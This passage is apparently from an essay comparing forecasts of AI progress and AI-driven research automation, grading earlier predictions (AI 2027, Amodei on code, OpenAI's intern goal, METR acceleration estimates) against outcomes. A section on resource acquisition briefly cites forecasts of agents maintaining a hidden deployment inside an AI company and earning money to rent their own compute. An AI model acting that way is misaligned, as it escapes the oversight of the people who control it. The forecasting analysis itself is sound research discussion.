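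*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even a single expert's median therefore leaves out much of that expert's uncertainty. Most of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than the warnings of AI company leaders.

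Asking people what would change their minds avoids some of these problems. For *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), METR and the institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much they would expect progress to speed up if AI systems achieved various hypothetical results. The answers can show whether two people disagree about what AI will achieve or about what would follow if it did. The survey was a pilot with only 18 participants.

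### Selection and timing

The shortest forecasts come mostly from people who chose to work on advanced AI or its risks. They are better informed, but skeptics had less reason to enter the field. A broader panel reduces this selection bias but includes people who have spent much less time on the subject, so it isn't clear which group's forecasts to average.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated it, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had overestimated it slightly. This is a reason to take the leaders' forecasts seriously over a year or two, but predicting when a company can do without researchers is harder than predicting the next version of a product.

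Most of the survey evidence is also old for research on AI. Field and colleagues finished their interviews more than a year before METR published its acceleration estimate. The institute's panel answered about six months before that estimate, and before AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved the Riemann hypothesis. If panellists answered again now, their medians would probably be earlier, but we can't infer from the AI Futures Project's large revision how much other people would revise theirs.

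Prediction markets are badly suited to this question, although they update continuously. A market has to settle its contracts on something the public can verify, such as a benchmark score or a company announcement. A market on announcements of "AGI" would mainly forecast what companies choose to say. In the interviews, 17 of 25 researchers expected companies and governments to reserve more of their most capable research systems for internal use, so an AI might build its successor unaided months before traders heard about it. People who expect AI to transform the economy also have little reason to lock up money for years in a bet that pays a modest sum after the transformation.

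### The case for longer timelines

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against a sudden transition in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect decades to pass between a new ability and its effects. They don't deny that AI is improving quickly. Kapoor helped create CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research, and declared it solved in December 2025.

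"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes progress in AI methods from the products built on them, and both from the slower change in how organisations work. A hospital, for example, has to establish that a system is safe, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A more capable model speeds up only some of these steps. This is a strong argument for a late date on the panel's milestone if reaching it requires real-world use. The argument also applies to an AI system that has to deal with customers, banks and landlords to earn money.

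This argument applies less well inside an AI company, which can give a new model to its own researchers within days. Narayanan and Kapoor make a different argument about AI research itself. They point out that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but that the field's central ideas change much more slowly. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and the Transformer has now dominated for most of a decade despite known weaknesses. In very large fields, researchers tend to crowd around established work, and new ideas have more difficulty attracting attention. Millions of AI systems doing research, all trained on the same literature, could make this worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect automation to keep increasing gradually, without a single moment at which recursive self-improvement begins.

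METR's results don't refute this argument. A doubling in the pace of progress is large, but people at Anthropic still choose the problems, and many of the gains could come from trying more variations of known methods. The argument is weakest where it infers a long timeline from a gradual increase. If AI's share of the work grows steadily, it could still reach 100% in a few years, perhaps without anyone noticing a particular turning point.

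Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a shorter estimate in October 2025. He thought it would take about a decade to build agents that could work like a capable employee, because models still lacked several basic abilities, including continual learning, the ability to remember and build on earlier work. Research teams rely heavily on years of shared experience, so an agent that starts each project almost from nothing might do excellent work for a week but never be able to direct a programme. As part of his evidence, Karpathy said that coding agents had been little help with his own project, but by January 2026 he reported that agents were writing most of his code. This change shows how soon a useful product can appear while models still lack an ability, but it doesn't show that they can learn continually.

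A doctoral student whom Field and colleagues interviewed gave another reason to expect delay. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. Models tend to learn what is typical in their data, whereas great research ideas are exceptions. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to find exceptions when checking them is cheap, but testing a new approach to training frontier models is expensive.

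### The missing forecasts of resource acquisition

Almost nobody has published a date for an AI system obtaining its own resources. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts come closest, and they cover a limited case and an extreme one. In August 2026, she forecast that agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company by February 2027. She also estimated that a fully self-sufficient AI population was five to ten years away, but that goes far beyond what the transition requires.

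The event between these two is an AI system earning enough to rent its own compute and keeping itself running without help. Clark says companies run entirely by AI systems may eventually emerge, but he gives no date. Participants in the interview study were asked whether a treaty should forbid AI systems from copying themselves, but not when the systems would be able to do so.

One reason for the gap is probably that AI research has benchmarks to extrapolate from, while resource acquisition has very few. Resource acquisition also depends on permission, which can change quickly. A company could give an agent a bank account tomorrow, and the bank could close it the next day. Forecasters could avoid some of this difficulty by specifying a test, such as whether an agent with a fixed starting budget can cover all its running costs for a year while people provide only services that any customer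 could buy. Without forecasts of this kind, the dates for automated AI research cover only half of the transition and leave out resource acquisition.

### From 2027 to the 2040s

A forecaster can put the date in the 2040s rather than 2027 without having a low opinion of current AI. According to Toner and colleagues, much of the disagreement among specialists comes from different assumptions about how AI research works, so people can interpret the same new data in ways that fit their existing views.

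The choice of milestone alone can shift a forecast by ten years or more, as with the panel's "every occupation". Forecasts of when AI will build its successor without human help depend heavily on whether success at easily checked tasks carries over to ordinary research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. The horizon on the easiest kind of task is therefore 40 to 60 times as long as on everyday company work, a gap of between five and six doublings. That is about two years of progress if the horizon doubles every four months, and more than three years if it doubles every seven. A gap of this size explains why one forecaster says 2027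 and another says 2030, but it doesn't explain forecasts in the 2040s unless progress on everyday work is also much slower.

A deliberate slowdown could delay the milestone. The November forecast of 2027 assumes no substantial slowdown, though many people who believe the forecast are asking for one. If someone sees a 70% chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 49%. An international agreement could postpone the milestone for as long as governments enforced it.

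Forecasts for the 2040s depend most on whether current methods are enough. One simple way to compare the two camps starts from Clark's remark about a fundamental deficiency. Suppose there is some chance that current methods lead to an AI system building its successor without human help by the end of 2028. If they don't, suppose researchers need a new idea as important as the Transformer, and that each year there is a 5% chance that someone finds it and makes it work. Such ideas have been rare, and the next one might not solve the right problem, so 5% is a reasonable figure for a sceptic.

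| Chance that current methods succeed by the end of 2028 | Median date for an unaided successor |
|---|---|
| 60% | Before the end of 2028 |
| 40% | Mid-2032 |
| 20% | Early 2038 |
| 0% | Mid-2042 |

The later dates are also sensitive to the assumed yearly chance of finding whatever current methods lack. At 20% a year, which might be reasonable if AI is helping with the search, even someone who gives current methods no chance would have a median of early 2032. A forecaster whose median is in the 2040s has to think both that current methods lack something essential and that today's AI systems will not do much to find it.

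By the same calculation, someone who gives current methods a 40% chance has a median forecast of mid-2032 today. If that person sees no unaided successor by the end of 2028, the median moves to mid-2042.

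## How earlier forecasts have fared

The dates forecast for an AI system to build its successor have not yet arrived, so the forecasters' record consists of shorter-term predictions about test scores, revenue, code and the pace of research, most of them from 2025.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about a fictional company that fully automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. The most relevant of the story's checkable figures is that, by the end of 2026, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast.

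In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It estimated how far each quantity had moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario, so half the predicted progress scored 0.5. Overall, it estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
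| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's head start over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned compute, so the forecasters averaged over categories to get 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. The forecasters also marked the research speed-up as behind schedule. One of them later explained, in a comment that Second Thoughts quotes, that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

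At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's final year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing also for slower growth in compute and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The forecasters had also moved their dates later during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Nine months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, both expected a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.

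METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress, which Lifland and colleagues consider five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's figure of 1.9 is for software research alone, whereas overall progress also includes growth in training compute. If better algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up requires software research to be about 2.05 times as fast (1 + 0.7 ÷ ⅔), slightly ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that increase, software research would be 1.36 times as fast, well behind the scenario.

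Time horizons are also shorter than forecast. The central run of the 2025 model has a horizon of about three working weeks at 80% success by the end of 2026. In November, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about one week at 50% success. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was between a fourteenth and a fifth of the 50% horizon. The same ratios would give GPT-6 Astra an 80% horizon of roughly three to seven hours, at most a sixteenth of the forecast. Either AI can speed up research a great deal before it becomes reliable at long tasks, or METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high. Most of the evidence that might settle this is in the part of METR's report that Anthropic redacted.

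### Amodei's prediction about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also quotes his more tentative prediction that AI would be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all the code anyone produced and described the prediction as a threat to thousands of jobs.

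On that reading, the prediction was wrong. Six months later, ITPro found that companies were using more AI-generated code but the industry-wide change had not happened. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested a more charitable reading, that Amodei meant Anthropic alone. By then, seven months after the prediction, he had said roughly that AI was writing 90% of the code there, but Ryan Greenblatt believed this was untrue. Anthropic's conservative count put the share above 80% by May 2026, eight months after the deadline.

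Amodei was still right about the direction of change, and his forecast was closer than a forecast of little change would have been, since Claude had written only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code in early 2025.

However, the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much human work it has replaced. If Claude wrote 80% of the code in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much as in 2024, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. Ordinary software generates some of that 20%, but much of Claude's code must have been extra rather than a replacement for what people used to write. Even a correct forecast of the share would have been little help in predicting the effect on jobs or the speed of research.

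### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI said it was on course for an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had reached the goal according to its own measurements, a qualification that Fortune (2026) repeated.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Fewer researchers were coming to the sessions where other teams helped them fix their experiments, and one team had stopped holding its sessions. But a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level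 planning.

It is fair to say that OpenAI met its "intern-level" goal, since interns also need some correction. But the goal was easy to meet because "intern-level" could describe many different systems and OpenAI decided which ones qualified. The company's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 will have the same problem. Outsiders could judge that goal properly if OpenAI published a test beforehand, including how much human help it allowed.

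### Greenblatt's estimate for 2026

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Greenblatt explained his reasoning at the start of April in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). He thought AI helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as if they worked 1.6 times as fast, but sped up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 or 1.2, because engineering is one of several inputs.

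If AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in October, his estimate for the year was too low. At the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, which is within his range.

His estimate for April may have been right at the time, but he may have been wrong about how quickly the extra speed from AI would rise. In that case, it would have grown from between 0.15 and 0.2 in early April to 0.7 by the end of October, doubling every three to four months. That is fast, but coding uplift may be growing about as quickly, judging by Anthropic's staff surveys.

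A year earlier, Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, as he recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Such progress might have meant 50% time horizons of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. He calculated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 over the longer run, and concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. He later wrote for Redwood Research that the next models, including Claude Opus 4.5, were significantly above his expectations.

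Others made similar mistakes in 2026. Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year in January, and by March she considered her predictions about software engineering much too conservative. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

### METR's pilot study

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

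The question could stay open until the end of 2028, because the last two-year period that counts starts in January 2027. Progress could still qualify by averaging three times the old pace over that period, for example by rising steadily from twice the old pace to four times. Staying at twice the old pace would not be enough. METR's measurement at Anthropic used a different scale and a later comparison period, so it gives only a rough idea of where progress stands.

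One part of the forecast already looks accurate. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow faster and considered post-training improvements the most likely source of a rapid acceleration. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, though the public evidence doesn't show how much post-training contributed.

The participants also said how certain results would change their forecasts. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. High scores on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would have little effect, because many participants already expected them by 2027. The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, the experts'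 median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when participants assumed a threefold acceleration.

### How researchers' dates moved between surveys

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers, asking people who have published at leading machine learning conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

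The answers depended even more on how the question was worded than on the year it was asked. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation, the 2023 answer was 2116, nearly seventy years later than the answer about tasks. In 2022, the answer had been 2164. Such large differences suggest that many respondents don't have a settled date in mind, so the surveys are better evidence of changes in opinion than of when AI will reach a milestone.

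In 2023 the researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. Agents in *RSI Arena* had already done more than that by autumn 2026.

The newer expert panel is probably also too cautious about one near-term result. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the best 80% horizon is now three to seven hours, reaching eight hours would take at most one and a half doublings. Even if each doubling takes seven months, that would happen by autumn 2027.

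### Whether the errors run in one direction

Forecasts of AI progress on benchmarks and forecasts of AI's effects on real work have each been too high in some cases and too low in others. This record does not fit well with the suggestion, sometimes made, that forecasters underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate effects on real work.

| | Too high or too early | Too low or too late |
|---|---|---|
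| Tests of ability | SWE-bench in 2025; *AI 2027*'s time horizon for the end of 2026 | Cotra's software forecasts for 2026; probably the expert panel's eight-hour tasks |
| Effects on real work | Amodei on code; predictions for METR's developer trial | Company revenue in 2025; Greenblatt's speed-up for 2026 |

In the developer trial, economists and machine learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time tasks took by nearly 40%, but developers using AI took 19% longer. Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey that Epoch AI helped analyse underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure. They also expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%.

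Some of the errors had more to do with the year being forecast than with the kind of forecast. Several predictions about AI's abilities in 2025 were too high, and several forecasters responded by moving their dates later or expecting steadier progress. AI then progressed faster in 2026 than they expected. Because these forecasters were reacting to the same few models, their errors were not independent, and averaging their forecasts would not have removed them. The same thing could happen again if progress is slower in 2027 than in 2026.

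Company forecasts tend to give dates that are too early, but there are few to judge. Amodei's forecast about code was too early, while OpenAI met its deadline by its own measure. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", with Nobel-level ability in most fields, by early 2027 is still open. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are a reason to take that prediction more seriously than Redwood Research did, but they cover only one field.

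This record is too short to support a correction such as "subtract two years from every forecast". Even if forecasters were equally likely to miss in either direction, four independent forecasts would all miss in the same direction one time in eight. The assessment of the forecasts for 2026 also depends largely on a single estimate from METR. If the true acceleration was 1.3, Greenblatt was about right, progress is behind the schedule in *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project had little reason to move its dates to 2027.

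METR's pilot question will also add little evidence about which group forecasts better. The experts gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the superforecasters gave it 8%, so the result will favour the experts by 2.5 to 1 if it happens and the superforecasters by only 1.15 to 1 if it doesn't. None of the predictions that have come due was about an AI system training its successor or covering its own costs, so even the forecasters with the best records have not shown that they can predict when either will happen.
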